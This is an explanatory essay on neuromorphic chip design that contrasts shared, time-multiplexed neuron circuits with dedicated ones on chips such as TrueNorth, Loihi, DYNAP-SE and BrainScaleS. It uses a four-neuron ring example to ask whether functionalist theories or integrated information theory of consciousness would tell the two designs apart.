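# Shared and dedicated neuron circuits in neuromorphic chips, and whether theories of consciousness tell them apart

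## Two ways to put a neuron on a chip

Neuromorphic chips are integrated circuits that compute with electronic models of nerve cells. The model neurons exchange spikes, brief all-or-none pulses like those that pass between neurons in a brain. The engineer Carver Mead coined the word "neuromorphic", and the field grew in the late 1980s from his observation that a transistor running at very low voltage can behave like the channels that let ions cross a nerve cell's membrane. Some designers give every neuron its own circuit, which is active all the time. Others store the state of many neurons in memory and have one circuit update them one after another, often going through them all a thousand times a second.

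Suppose two chips, one of each type, run the same network and produce the same spikes using different physical parts. Does any theory of consciousness treat them differently? Consciousness here means phenomenal consciousness, which a system has if there is something it is like to be that system. Some theories tie it to the computation a system carries out, and others to how the system's physical parts act on one another.

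### The leaky integrate-and-fire neuron

A biological neuron collects input through branching fibres called dendrites and combines it in the cell body. It sends the result down a single long fibre, the axon, which meets the dendrites of other neurons at junctions called synapses. Inputs raise or lower the voltage across the cell's membrane, called the membrane potential. When the potential reaches a threshold, the neuron fires a spike and the potential drops back. Since all spikes are alike, the information lies in which neuron fired and when.

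Most neuromorphic chips strip this process down. Frenkel, Bol and Indiveri (2021), in *Bottom-Up and Top-Down Approaches for the Design of Neuromorphic Processing Systems*, trace the simplest model to Louis Lapicque, who in 1907 described a neuron as something that adds up incoming current and fires at a threshold. Later modellers added a leak, so that recent input counts for more than old input, and the result is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. It has two ingredients, according to Neuronal Dynamics' *Introduction*: a linear differential equation for the membrane potential and a threshold for firing. The shape of the spike itself plays no part. Lecturers at EPFL, the Swiss technical university in Lausanne, write the equation as

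τ du/dt = −(u − u_rest) + R·I(t)

where u is the membrane potential, u_rest the level to which it returns when nothing happens, I(t) the incoming current, R the resistance of the membrane, and τ the time constant, which sets how fast the neuron forgets. When u reaches the threshold, the neuron fires and u resets. In the textbook version by the Gershman Lab, the membrane is a capacitor that input current charges, that loses charge through a resistor, and that discharges when a spike occurs.

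A digital chip cannot follow this equation continuously, so it advances in steps. The period in which it updates every neuron once is a tick, often one millisecond long. Without input, the solution of the equation is an exponential decay: over a tick of length Δt, the distance between u and its resting level shrinks by the factor λ = e^(−Δt/τ). If V stands for that distance, and each arriving spike raises V at once by a fixed amount, the weight of the connection, the equation becomes

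V(t+1) = λV(t) + (sum of the weights of the connections on which a spike has arrived)

If the new V is at or above the threshold, the neuron fires and V goes back to zero. With a tick of one millisecond and a time constant of 20 milliseconds, λ is about 0.95, so V decays by about 5% per tick.

Some neuron models are far more detailed. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which follows the biophysics closely, needs four coupled nonlinear equations per neuron, and several chips implement models of intermediate detail. The leaky integrate-and-fire model is enough here, because a designer who chooses it must still decide how many physical circuits to build.

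### Virtual and dedicated neurons

A *dedicated neuron* has its own physical circuit. A *virtual neuron* has its state stored in memory and shares its update circuit with other neurons. The shared circuit updates these neurons one after another, which engineers call time-multiplexing. A micro step is one hardware update within a tick, in which the shared circuit serves one neuron.

Windhager, Ratschbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Power Spiking Neural Network Acceleration with Differential Time Representation*, designed the same networks both ways. For a benchmark of spoken digits, one version has a separate circuit for each of the 256 neurons in a hidden layer. The other has 64 circuits per hidden layer and a memory that holds 256 membrane potentials. The circuits load 64 potentials, apply the decay, add the weights, check the threshold, write the results back and take the next batch,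 so each circuit serves four virtual neurons. They report 92.46% accuracy for both versions. Both use the same network with the same weights, and the designers ran 1,000 simulations of each version and compared the results with a bit-accurate software model. These checks are better evidence of matching activity than the shared accuracy, since two networks can score alike while their neurons behave differently. They have not made a chip, so all of their figures come from circuit synthesis and simulation.

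As a custom chip, the version with dedicated neurons would classify about 12,000 recordings a second at 20 microjoules each, compared with about 6,800 at 44 microjoules for the version with virtual neurons. Virtual neurons save only about 13% of the silicon area, because the extra memory takes up much of the room left by the missing circuits. Sharing each circuit among more neurons saves more. Frenkel and colleagues say that sharing usually reduces area by a factor of ten to a thousand, but that the traffic to and from memory uses power at every update. Dedicated circuits avoid this traffic but leak a little current all the time, even when idle. Designers in this literature choose between the two on area, power and speed, not with consciousness in mind.

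### Shared or dedicated, digital or analog

Writers often confuse the choice between virtual and dedicated neurons with the choice between digital and analog circuits. A digital circuit stores a neuron's value as a binary number and calculates the next value from the formula. An analog circuit holds the value as a physical quantity, such as the charge on a capacitor, and the leak is a real current that drains it. The two choices are easy to confuse because many well-known chips with virtual neurons are digital and many with dedicated neurons are analog. The survey by Frenkel and colleagues includes working examples of all four combinations.

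| | Digital | Analog or mixed-signal |
|---|---|---|
| **Shared circuit (virtual neurons)** | TrueNorth, Loihi, SpiNNaker: binary values in memory, which logic or processor cores update in turn | IFAT, Mayr's 64-neuron chip: charges on capacitors, which common circuitry updates in turn |
| **Own circuit (dedicated neurons)** | μBrain: separate logic and storage cells for every neuron | Neurogrid, DYNAPs, BrainScaleS: a separate analog circuit for every neuron |

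The combinations in the lower left and upper right are rare, but they matter most for keeping the two distinctions separate. μBrain is fully digital, yet each of its 336 neurons has its own circuitry. IFAT and the chip that Mayr and colleagues built store membrane potentials as electric charge, yet many neurons take turns on the same hardware. Indiveri and Sandamirskaya (2019), in *The importance of space and time in neuromorphic cognitive agents*, list IFAT among the analog systems and write that the analog approach requires a distinct physical circuit for each neuron. This could lead readers to think that IFAT's neurons don't share hardware, but Frenkel and colleagues, who consider the chip individually, classify it as time-multiplexed. They also mention a partly shared design that time-multiplexes the synapses but gives each neuron its own circuit.

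How a chip handles time depends on both choices. In an analog chip with dedicated neurons, Indiveri and Sandamirskaya explain, each neuron's state evolves by itself at its own pace and, in Mead's phrase, "time represents itself". A shared circuit has to fetch each neuron's state from memory and write it back. If the neuron leaks, a clock must trigger these updates periodically, because a number in memory does not decay. Frenkel and colleagues count time as simulated in all digital designs, even those with a circuit for each neuron, and in time-multiplexed analog designs. TrueNorth and Neurogrid therefore differ in two or three ways at once, and if a theory implied different conclusions about the two chips, it would be hard to tell which difference was responsible.

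### Four neurons in a ring

The comparison is clearer in a very small network of four neurons, A, B, C and D, connected in a ring. A sends its spikes to B, B to C, C to D, and D back to A. Each neuron stores a whole number. On each tick it halves the number, rounding down, and adds 4 if its predecessor fired on the tick before. If the result is 4 or more, the neuron fires and resets to zero. This is the discrete formula above with λ = 1/2, a weight of 4 and a threshold of 4.

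Halving is a convenient leak for digital hardware because a circuit can do it by shifting a binary number one place to the right, with no multiplication. Windhager and colleagues chose a decay of one half for that reason. A neuron with this decay loses its stored input quickly. Its time constant is about 1.4 ticks, or 1.4 milliseconds at the usual tick length, while Indiveri and Sandamirskaya recommend 5 to 500 milliseconds for circuits that process speech, gestures or signals from the body. The ring is a toy example of the arithmetic and is not meant to be biologically realistic.

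If A has just fired and the other neurons hold zero, the ring runs like this:

| Tick | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | fires | silent | silent | silent |
| 1 | silent | fires | silent | silent |
| 2 | silent | silent | fires | silent |
| 3 | silent | silent | silent | fires |
| 4 | fires | silent | silent | silent |

One spike travels around the ring with a period of four ticks. A neuron never carries more than 3 from one tick to the next, because at 4 it would have fired and reset. Halving and rounding down leaves at most 1, so the neuron stays silent unless a spike arrives, which raises it to at least 4 and makes it fire. Each neuron therefore fires exactly when its predecessor fired on the previous tick, whatever value it carried over, and any of the sixteen possible patterns of firing and silence just rotates around the ring. Two spikes on opposite sides have a period of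 two ticks, and a silent ring stays silent.

The ring can be built in two ways, both in digital logic. In the dedicated version, four copies of a small circuit each halve, add and compare at the same time, and a wire runs from each copy to the next. The shared version has one such circuit and a memory with an entry for each neuron, and the circuit takes four micro steps per tick to update A, B, C and D. At the end of each tick, every neuron's value and every spike are the same in both versions. Keeping both versions digital leaves sharing as the only difference in the design of the neurons. It also keeps the match exact. Low-voltage analog circuits are sensitive to noise, temperature and small manufacturing differences between transistors, as Frenkel and colleagues note, so an analog ring would follow the rule only approximately.

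Integrated information theory (IIT), which identifies consciousness with the cause-effect structure that a physical system has for itself, also usually studies toy systems like these. The review *Integrated information theory* (2026) uses networks whose components all update together in discrete time, by rules that their connections specify. The dedicated ring has that form, but in the shared ring only the record taken once per tick does.

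### Computation and causal structure

Functionalism is the view that a state is a pain or a belief because of its role, meaning what causes it, what it causes, and how it interacts with other states of the system. Computational functionalism narrows this to computational roles, so that performing the right computation is enough for consciousness, whatever the hardware. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, think it is probably the dominant view among computer scientists. Applying it to the rings requires a criterion for when a machine performs a computation. Abreu and Pedersen (2024), in *Neuromorphic Programming*, adopt one from Horsman and colleagues, which requires a known way to encode the inputs into the machine and decode its physical outputs so that the decoded results match the abstract function. Both rings meet this criterion for the four-neuron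 rule, and every neuron also passes through the same values on both. A computational functionalist could separate them only by counting the fetching and storing as part of the computation that matters, and would then have to explain why those steps should affect experience. Otherwise the two rings are equally conscious or, much more plausibly for four neurons, equally unconscious. This conclusion is an inference from the definitions.

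Causal-structure theories, of which IIT is the leading example, make consciousness depend on how a system's physical parts affect one another. Chandaria and colleagues explain that an algorithm is a coarser description of a system than its causal structure, so many causal structures can implement the same algorithm. According to IIT, some of the detail that the algorithm leaves out matters for consciousness. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), a framework for classifying objections to machine consciousness, notes that under IIT two substrates can be functionally equivalent without having equivalent cause-effect structures, and that some of the theory's proponents take it to be incompatible with computational functionalism. The two rings differ in causal structure. In the dedicated ring, neurons A and B are separate pieces of silicon, and forcing A to fire changes B on the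 next tick. In the shared ring, the same circuit updates both neurons, and A influences B through a memory entry. A theory based on physical parts could therefore distinguish the rings, while a theory based only on computation could not. Theories based on outward behaviour could not distinguish them either, because both rings behave the same way, and nor could theories that require a living, self-maintaining body, because neither chip has one.

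None of this settles what a causal-structure theory would conclude, because that depends on what the theory counts as a part and over what stretch of time. Chandaria and colleagues describe spiking chips in general as having no central clock, with each neuron running on its own continuous timeline, and suggest that uniting memory and processing in one unit may give a more integrated causal structure. This description fits chips with dedicated analog neurons but not TrueNorth or Loihi, which Indiveri and Sandamirskaya name as examples of shared, time-multiplexed circuits. In those chips, the neurons' states have to travel between memory and the update circuit. A claim that chips with virtual neurons are more integrated would therefore need a separate argument.

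## How one circuit updates many neurons in turn

A chip with virtual neurons consists mostly of repeated cores, each with its own memory and update circuitry. IBM's TrueNorth, from 2014, has 4,096 cores with 256 neurons each. In total it has about a million neurons and 5.4 billion transistors, according to *A million spiking-neuron integrated circuit with a scalable communication network and interface*, the paper that introduced it. Intel's Loihi has 128 cores with up to 1,024 neurons each. On SpiNNaker, each core is a general-purpose processor that updates its neurons in software.

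### One tick on a TrueNorth core

An IBM patent, *Multiplexing physical neurons to optimize power and area* (Alcarez-Icaza Rivera, Arthur and colleagues, 2015), sets out the procedure for a core that runs 256 neurons on one circuit. The patent covers a family of designs and does not name TrueNorth, but its steps agree with other accounts of the chip, and all five of its inventors also co-wrote *TrueNorth* (Akopyan, Sawada and colleagues), a paper on the chip's design.

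The core's memory has one row per neuron. On TrueNorth a row has 410 bits, according to lecture slides from the University of Utah. Of these, 256 record which of the core's 256 input lines connect to the neuron. The others include four weights, a leak, a threshold, the membrane potential, and the address and delivery time for the neuron's spikes. The 256 rows add up to about 12.8 kilobytes, close to the 12.75 kilobytes of memory per core that *Low-Power Neuromorphic Hardware for Signal Processing Applications* (2019) reports. One tick then goes like this:

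1. Spikes reach the core as small data packets, each with the address of one input line. The core writes them into a table called the scheduler, which has a column for every input line and a row for every coming tick.
2. At the start of the tick, the core reads the scheduler's row for that tick. Its 256 bits show which input lines carry a spike.
3. A scanner, which is in effect a counter, selects the first neuron, and the core reads that neuron's row from memory.
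4. The circuit checks the active lines against the neuron's connections and adds a weight to the potential for every match. Then it adds the leak, which in this design is a fixed amount and not a fraction of the potential.
5. The circuit compares the result with the threshold. If the potential is higher, the circuit resets it to zero and sends out a packet with the destination address from the neuron's row.
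6. The core writes the potential back to memory, and the scanner moves on to the next neuron.

Address-event routing sends each spike as a digital address over wires that many neurons share. A TrueNorth address has 26 bits. Eight select an input line, and the other 18 give the distance to the target core in each direction across the chip, according to the designers, quoted by Portside. A neuron has room for only one such address. To reach several cores, the programmer must copy the neuron into several rows of memory, each with a different destination, according to *A Digital Neuromorphic Architecture Efficiently Facilitating Complex Synaptic Response Functions* (2017). One neuron in the model can therefore become several virtual neurons on the chip.

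Descriptions of TrueNorth differ on whether the neurons in a core share a circuit, but the evidence that they do is stronger. The 2019 review of low-power hardware states that each core time-multiplexes its neuron circuit over up to 256 neurons, and *FPGA Based Emulation Environment for Neuromorphic Architectures* (2020) describes a copy of a TrueNorth core that evaluates the neurons one after another in a single block. *Memory and information processing in neuromorphic systems* (2015) instead counts 256 neuron circuits per core, which would give each neuron a dedicated circuit.

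### The ring in eight micro steps

The shared version of the four-neuron ring can follow the same procedure, with halving in place of the fixed leak. Its memory holds one number for each neuron and two spike buffers of four bits each. During a tick, the circuit only reads from one buffer, which holds the previous tick's spikes, and only writes to the other, which collects the current tick's spikes. At the end of the tick, the buffers swap roles, and the circuit clears the one it will write to next. Outside the memory, a counter selects the neuron, and a working register holds its number while the circuit calculates.

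Suppose A fired on tick 0, as before, and C starts with a leftover 3, so that a stored number changes during the trace. The last column shows the buffer for new spikes, in the order A, B, C, D.

| Tick | Micro step | Neuron | Number read | Predecessor fired on last tick? | Working register | Number written | New spikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | A | 0 | no | 0 | 0 | 0000 |
| 1 | 2 | B | 0 | yes | 0, then 4: fires | 0 | 0100 |
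| 1 | 3 | C | 3 | no | 3, then 1 | 1 | 0100 |
| 1 | 4 | D | 0 | no | 0 | 0 | 0100 |
| 2 | 1 | A | 0 | no | 0 | 0 | 0000 |
| 2 | 2 | B | 0 | no | 0 | 0 | 0000 |
| 2 | 3 | C | 1 | yes | 1, then 0, then 4: fires | 0 | 0010 |
| 2 | 4 | D | 0 | no | 0 | 0 | 0010 |

The counter changes at every micro step, but the memory changes in only three of the eight. On tick 1, one spike bit changes when the circuit serves B, and C's stored number drops from 3 to 1 when it serves C. On tick 2, both C's number and a spike bit change when it serves C. In the other five micro steps, the circuit writes back the values it read. The buffers swap at the end of each tick, so the new spikes become the next tick's input.

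B's spike is already in memory when the circuit serves C on tick 1, but C does not respond to it until tick 2, because on tick 1 the circuit reads only the buffer with the spikes of tick 0. Each micro step reads the neuron's own number and the old spikes, then writes the neuron's own number and its own bit in the new buffer. No micro step uses what another wrote in the same tick, so the circuit could serve the neurons in any order, or four circuits could serve them all at once, with the same result.

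A ring with only one spike bit per neuron would produce the wrong spikes. If A had fired and the circuit updated the neurons in the order A, B, C, D, it would overwrite A's spike before updating B, and the ring would fall silent on tick 1. If D had fired instead, A would fire, B would respond to A's new spike, C to B's and D to C's, and all four would fire within one tick. No other order solves this, because the neuron updated first always has a successor that is updated later, after the old spike has been overwritten.

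On a real chip, spikes also take time to travel, and one for a neighbouring core may arrive well before one that has to cross the chip. If each took effect on arrival, the result would depend on network traffic. Alcarez-Icaza Rivera and colleagues solve this by fixing the total delay. In their example, every spike takes effect nine ticks after the neuron fires, so a spike that arrives after three ticks stays in the scheduler for six more. They also describe a version with two buffers, like the ring's. On TrueNorth, each neuron has a four-bit delay, and the Utah slides recommend a later delivery time when a burst of spikes might overload the network.

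### What remains of a neuron between its turns

While the circuit is updating other neurons, a virtual neuron consists only of stored bits. On TrueNorth these include its potential, connections, weights, threshold and destination, so nearly everything that distinguishes one neuron from another is data. The potential changes from tick to tick, but the rest changes only when someone reprograms the chip, not through learning.

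Some quantities exist only while the circuit serves the neuron, such as the running potential, which the patent treats as a temporary variable. In the trace, the 4 that makes B fire appears in the working register. The circuit compares it with the threshold and writes 0 back to memory, so the memory never holds the 4. In the dedicated ring, the same 4 would appear in B's own adder. With 256 neurons and a tick of one millisecond, each TrueNorth neuron has the circuit for at most 3.9 microseconds per tick, or 0.4% of the time.

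Loihi also uses the memory location for a neuron's voltage to count down its refractory period, the pause after a spike during which the neuron cannot fire again. Because of this reuse, the chip's voltage just after a spike differs from the voltage in *Brian2Loihi* (2021), a program that runs Loihi's update rule on an ordinary computer. The program's spikes still matched the chip's at every step of a 100,000-tick simulation, which is good evidence that a tick-by-tick rule captures everything about these neurons that affects their spikes.

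The trace simplifies real hardware by having each micro step finish before the next begins. Many chips use a pipeline, in which one stage of the circuit reads a neuron's state while a later stage is still calculating another neuron's. Loihi also splits some of the work, such as fetching weights, into as many as four parallel streams, according to WikiChip's *Loihi*. The neurons still share the circuit, but it may hold intermediate results for several of them at once.

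### What ends a tick

TrueNorth combines a clock with event-driven circuits. A global clock starts a tick every millisecond, although engineers can run the chip faster. *TrueHappiness* (2016), a project that recognised emotions with the chip, describes the processing of potentials within a tick as asynchronous, meaning that no clock paces it. The Utah slides instead describe the neuron circuit as clocked but active only when a separate controller triggers it. In their account, that controller, the scheduler and the network that carries spikes all work without a clock. The power used for communication therefore depends on the number of spikes. But each core goes through all 256 of its neurons on every tick, even if none of them spike, because the leak applies to every neuron.

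Loihi's cores work without a clock and end each tick by exchanging messages. According to Davies (2018), who directed Intel's neuromorphic laboratory, every core updates its neurons and sends a message for each one that fires. These messages travel to their destinations, and then the cores exchange barrier messages to signal that they have finished, and the next tick begins. WikiChip divides this last stage into two phases. In the first, the chip clears out any spikes still in transit, so a slow route cannot make a spike arrive a tick late. In the second, it notifies all cores to advance to the next tick.

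A tick on Loihi therefore lasts as long as its computation and communication require, as Intel's engineers found on a machine with 98,304 cores in *Neuromorphic Nearest-Neighbor Search Using Intel's Pohoiki Springs* (2020). Two successive ticks can take different amounts of real time, even though they count equally in the neuron's equation.

Intel's Loihi 2, introduced in 2021, keeps both the cores with their own memory and the barrier. Timcheck, Pierro and Shrestha (2026), in *A Compute and Communication Runtime Model for Loihi 2*, report systems of up to 1,152 chips with 1.15 billion neurons, or about 7,800 per core. Loihi 2's neurons can send whole numbers as well as plain spikes, and they do not have to follow the leaky integrate-and-fire rule. In an optimisation program the three engineers tested, the neurons alternate between calculating a probability and flipping their state at random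 with that probability.

Newer designs still use barriers. *AIGOR* (2026), a modular architecture for spiking networks, ends every tick with an exchange in which each core signals to every other. Its designers note that this scales poorly with the number of cores, and propose synchronising each core only with its nearest neighbours, which would still keep the spikes of different ticks in the right order.

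On SpiNNaker the shared circuit is an ARM processor, the kind found in many phones. Each chip has 18 processors, and a board holds 48 chips (Abderrahmane, Lemaire and Miramond, 2019, *Design Space Exploration of Hardware Spiking Neurons for Embedded Artificial Intelligence*). Each processor has its own small memory, and the processors on a chip also share a memory. A program does the halving, adding and comparing, and the counter that selects the next neuron is one of its variables. SpiNNaker can therefore run any neuron model that someone can write as a program, whereas TrueNorth users can only change the settings of a rule built into the circuit. Spikes travel between processors as packets that contain the address of the neuron that fired.

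| Chip | Cores per chip | Neurons per core | What updates the neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrueNorth | 4,096 | 256 | A clocked circuit, active only when triggered |
| Loihi | 128 | Up to 1,024 | A circuit without a clock |
| Loihi 2 | 128 | About 7,800 in the largest systems | A circuit without a clock |
| SpiNNaker | 18 | Depends on the program | A processor running software |

### Area against speed

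Engineers share circuits because transistors are much faster than the neurons they model. Wang, Thakur and colleagues (2015), in *A neuromorphic hardware architecture using the Neural Engineering Framework for pattern recognition*, calculated how many neurons one circuit can serve on an FPGA, a chip whose logic engineers can rearrange after manufacture. At 266 million clock cycles per second, a cycle takes about 3.75 nanoseconds. By updating a new neuron on every cycle, one physical neuron circuit can update 262,144 virtual neurons in just under a millisecond, which is often short enough to simulate neurons in real time.

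This is a calculation, not a measurement. Wang and colleagues built a system with 128 physical neurons, each of which serves 64 virtual ones, for 8,192 in all. Its neurons calculate a firing rate directly instead of spiking, because a spiking neuron needs time to show how fast it is firing. The system recognised handwritten digits with 96.55% accuracy at 5.12 million digits per second. A single physical neuron could have served all 8,192 virtual ones at the same clock speed, but each digit would have taken about 128 times as long.

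Memory is the other limit, because the circuit needs a different neuron's state on every cycle. Wang and colleagues stored everything on the chip because external memory could not easily deliver data fast enough, but on-chip memory rarely exceeds a few tens of megabytes. A design with 262,144 neurons on one circuit would consist mostly of memory.

Timcheck and colleagues modeled how long a tick takes on Loihi 2 and compared the model's estimates with measured times. The chip does five things at the same time, so the model sets the shortest possible tick equal to the time the slowest one takes. Three of them happen in the busiest core, which updates its neurons, multiplies incoming signals by weights, and reads those weights from memory. The model estimates the time for each by multiplying the number of operations by the time one operation takes. The fourth is the barrier, and the fifth is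 carrying traffic on the busiest connection, which takes the number of bits divided by the connection's bandwidth. In their tests, the estimates correlated with measured times at 0.97 or better.

The time per neuron update was measured by putting 4,095 neurons that never fire on a single core, so that updating neurons took up nearly the whole tick, and dividing the length of the tick by the number of neurons. This works because a shared circuit needs more time for every neuron added to the core, once there are enough neurons to outweigh the barrier. If each neuron had its own circuit, adding neurons would add circuits and the updates would take no longer.

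Designers can also choose something between a single shared circuit and one circuit per neuron. Alcarez-Icaza Rivera and colleagues describe a core that divides N neurons among any number of circuits from one to N − 1. In another version, neurons from several cores share a single circuit, which lowers the power the memory uses when idle.

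## Giving each neuron its own circuit, and what neurons still share

On a chip with dedicated neurons, each neuron keeps its state in its own circuit, so the chip doesn't need a counter to select the next neuron or a memory to hold its potential between turns. The neurons still have to send spikes to one another, and on most of these chips the spikes travel one at a time over shared wires. Both the separate circuits and the shared wires matter to a causal-structure theory.

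### A leak made of electric current

A transistor controls the current between two of its terminals through the voltage on a third, the gate. Digital designers use it as a switch and treat it as off when the gate voltage is below a threshold, usually a few hundred millivolts. A small current flows even then, and in this *subthreshold* range it depends exponentially on the gate voltage:

I = I₀ · e^(κV/U_T)

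Here V is the gate voltage and I₀ is the tiny current that flows when V is zero. U_T is the thermal voltage, about 25 millivolts at room temperature, and κ is a number somewhat below one that depends on the transistor. If κ is 0.7, the current grows tenfold for every 82 millivolts. Mead's comparison between transistors and ion channels is based on this law, because the share of a membrane's channels that are open also varies roughly exponentially with voltage over part of its range.

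*DYNAP-SE2* (Richter, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes a chip from Zurich whose neurons use a circuit called the differential pair integrator. The circuit stores its state as charge on a capacitor. The capacitor's voltage V drives the gate of an output transistor, and the current I through that transistor represents the membrane potential.

Without input, another transistor drains the capacitor with a constant current I_τ, so the voltage falls at a steady rate:

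C dV/dt = −I_τ

The output current is an exponential function of the voltage, so by the chain rule it changes at the rate dI/dt = (κ/U_T) · I · dV/dt. Substituting the steady fall in voltage gives

τ dI/dt = −I, with τ = C·U_T / (κ·I_τ)

The current decays exponentially because the voltage falls at a constant rate and every equal drop in voltage divides the current by the same factor.

Input arrives as a current I_in. A pair of transistors divides it so that only the fraction I_g/(I_g + I) reaches the capacitor, where I_g is a constant current that sets the gain. With this term included, the same substitution gives

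τ dI/dt = −I + (I_in/I_τ) · I_g·I/(I_g + I)

When I is much larger than I_g, the last fraction is close to I_g, and the equation becomes

τ dI/dt = −I + (I_g/I_τ) · I_in

This has the form of the leaky integrate-and-fire equation, τ du/dt = −(u − u_rest) + R·I(t), and the terms match as follows:

| In the neuron model | In the circuit |
|---|---|
| Distance from rest, u − u_rest | Output current I, measured from its resting level |
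| Resting level, u_rest | The level at which a constant background input holds I |
| Time constant, τ | C·U_T / (κ·I_τ) |
| Resistance, R | I_g/I_τ, a plain number because input and output are both currents |
| Input, I(t) | I_in |
| Threshold | A reference current that the circuit compares with I |

The match is only approximate. It fails when I is small compared with I_g, which can happen just after a spike, when the current restarts from near zero. While I is that small, the voltage rather than the current rises in proportion to the accumulated input.

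The capacitor in each DYNAP-SE2 neuron has a capacitance of 7.72 picofarads. With the typical values above, a leak of about 14 picoamps (trillionths of an ampere) gives the neuron a time constant of 20 milliseconds. Each millisecond, the voltage then falls by about 1.8 millivolts and the current by about 5%. The digital formula with the same time constant also gives a loss of about 5% per one-millisecond tick. At the lowest leak setting, Richter and colleagues measured a fall of only 108 millivolts per second, so a neuron can hold a trace of its input for up to about five seconds.

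### How time represents itself

A digital chip applies a millisecond's worth of leak at each tick, however long the tick takes, and if it stops between ticks, its neurons do not change. In a subthreshold neuron, the time the capacitor takes to drain is the time the model describes, which is what Mead meant by "time represents itself". The circuit needs no variable for time, and an engineer cannot pause a neuron without interfering with its current.

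Durations therefore have to exist physically, even for very brief events. A spike on DYNAP-SE2 lasts less than a nanosecond, too short to have much effect on an analog neuron, so every synapse contains a circuit called a pulse extender. It charges a small capacitor when a spike arrives and sends out current until the capacitor has drained. The voltage on this capacitor is the only record of how much of the pulse is left, so the circuit cannot keep track of two pulses at once. If another spike arrives before the pulse ends, the basic version of the circuit restarts the pulse. The version with an adjustable delay ignores a spike that arrives while an earlier one is still waiting. TrueNorth's scheduler can keep track of more than one pending spike because it has a row for every coming tick.

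The same principle applies to much slower processes. Each DYNAP-SE2 neuron can adjust its own gain until it fires at a chosen average rate, which took about 15 minutes in one measurement. During that time, the neuron's past activity affected its behaviour through voltages that drifted by themselves. Nothing in the neuron divides its history into steps, so anyone who records it in steps has to choose their length.

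### DYNAP-SE and Neurogrid

*A scalable multi-core architecture with heterogeneous memory structures* (Moradi, Qiao and colleagues, 2017) introduced DYNAP-SE, the predecessor of DYNAP-SE2. Both chips have 1,024 neurons in four cores of 256. On DYNAP-SE, each neuron has its own leaky integrate-and-fire circuit, with extra feedback for adaptation and a refractory period. Beside this circuit, it has 64 small memory entries, one for each incoming connection, and each entry has a pulse extender.

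A neuron's 64 connections share four of the integrators described above, one for each type of connection: fast excitation, slow excitation and two types of inhibition. Connections of the same type can share an integrator because it is linear while its approximation holds, so its response to many spike trains is the sum of its responses to each one. Different neurons do not share integrators.

Neurons on DYNAP-SE2 also share most of their settings, which come from a single generator per core. Giving every neuron and synapse its own would mean setting about a million values. Only a few settings, such as weights and delays, vary from synapse to synapse. Neurons with the same settings still behave differently because their transistors differ slightly. When Richter and colleagues measured the longest possible refractory period across a core, it was 1.58 seconds with a standard deviation of 0.10.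 According to *Low-Power Neuromorphic Hardware for Signal Processing Applications*, DYNAP users exploit this variation in methods that need randomness or diversity among neurons.

On DYNAP-SE2, users can join the excitatory dendrites of neighbouring neurons into a grid with adjustable resistors, so that current entering one neuron spreads to those around it. When Richter and colleagues sent a spike to a single neuron, they measured a bump of raised potentials across its neighbours. With the grid switched on, the neurons still have separate circuits, but their states affect each other directly and continuously, without spikes. Users can also merge the dendrites of four neurons into one, which gives that neuron 256 connections and leaves a quarter as many neurons. The number of circuits is therefore an upper limit on the number of neurons in the model.

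Stanford's Neurogrid is much larger, with 16 chips of 65,536 subthreshold neurons each, about a million in all. Abderrahmane and colleagues describe a branching network that carries spikes between its chips and can deliver one spike to several places. Indiveri and Sandamirskaya list its synaptic weights as shared. Neurogrid thus combines dedicated neuron circuits with connections that have much less circuitry of their own.

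### The faster chips from Heidelberg

Engineers in Heidelberg built their Spikey chip to run much faster than the brain. Jeltsch, Pfeil and colleagues (2013) describe it in *Six networks on a universal neuromorphic computing substrate*. The voltage on a capacitor represents the membrane potential. In the simplest case, with no input, this voltage V follows C dV/dt = −g(V − E), where C is the capacitance, E the resting voltage and g the conductance of the leak. The time constant is C/g, and the engineers made it about 10,000 times shorter than in a biological neuron, so a membrane that would take 10 milliseconds to relax in a brain takes about a microsecond on Spikey.

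A faster leak needs a smaller capacitor or a larger current, and larger currents push transistors above threshold, where the exponential law no longer holds. The Heidelberg chips are not all subthreshold designs, but they have dedicated neurons that run in continuous time. Mead's phrase applies to them only with a conversion factor, since a microsecond of real time stands for ten milliseconds in the model. They also can't process live signals unless the signals are sped up. In Jeltsch and colleagues' experiments, a separate chip stored the input spikes in advance and played them to Spikey at high speed.

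Spikey has 384 neurons, but experimenters could use only 192 at the time because of a technical limitation. Each neuron has its own membrane and an adjustable leak, but groups of 96 neurons share most voltage settings, including the threshold. To correct for differences between the leaks, Jeltsch and colleagues set a neuron's threshold so low that it fired without input. At the level they chose, the membrane voltage took one time constant to climb from reset to threshold, so they could read the time constant from the intervals between spikes.

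The later BrainScaleS system put about 500 connected chips on a single silicon wafer. Its successor, BrainScaleS-2, exists as a single chip with 512 neuron circuits and 131,072 synapse circuits, and runs 1,000 times faster than biological neurons, according to *A Scalable Approach to Modeling on Accelerated Neuromorphic Hardware* (2022). Users can join several neuron circuits into one larger neuron with distinct compartments.

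Two digital processors beside the analog part of BrainScaleS-2 handle slower changes in the network, such as learning (Schemmel, Billaudelle and colleagues, 2020, *Accelerated Analog Neuromorphic Computing*). The processors measure how spike times at the synapses are related and can rewrite the weights. While a network learns, its neurons therefore depend on shared digital circuits as well as on each other.

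### One spike from neuron to neuron

Suppose the four-neuron ring runs on a single core of DYNAP-SE, and A fires. The spike reaches B through several stages of address-event routing, because no wire runs from A to B.

A's circuit sends a request to the address encoder that all neurons on the core use. The encoder converts the request into A's address and passes it to the core's router. Wherever two spikes reach a common point at the same time, an arbiter lets one through and holds the other back. The router uses A's address to look up as many as four 20-bit entries in its routing memory. Each entry gives a destination chip and core, and a 10-bit number called a tag. In the ring, the destination is A's own core, so the router sends the tag straight back.

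The core then broadcasts the tag to all 256 neurons over a shared bus. Each neuron compares it with the 64 tags in its own memory, so the core makes 16,384 comparisons at once. B holds A's tag, so its matching entry starts a pulse. The pulse extender stretches the pulse, and an integrator turns it into a current that raises B's potential. C and D hold other tags and do not respond. The broadcast, including the comparison, takes 27 nanoseconds.

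The connection from A to B therefore consists of matching numbers in two memories, and writing A's tag into C's memory as well creates a second connection. Two neurons can use the same tag, but Richter and colleagues point out that the receiving core then cannot tell their spikes apart.

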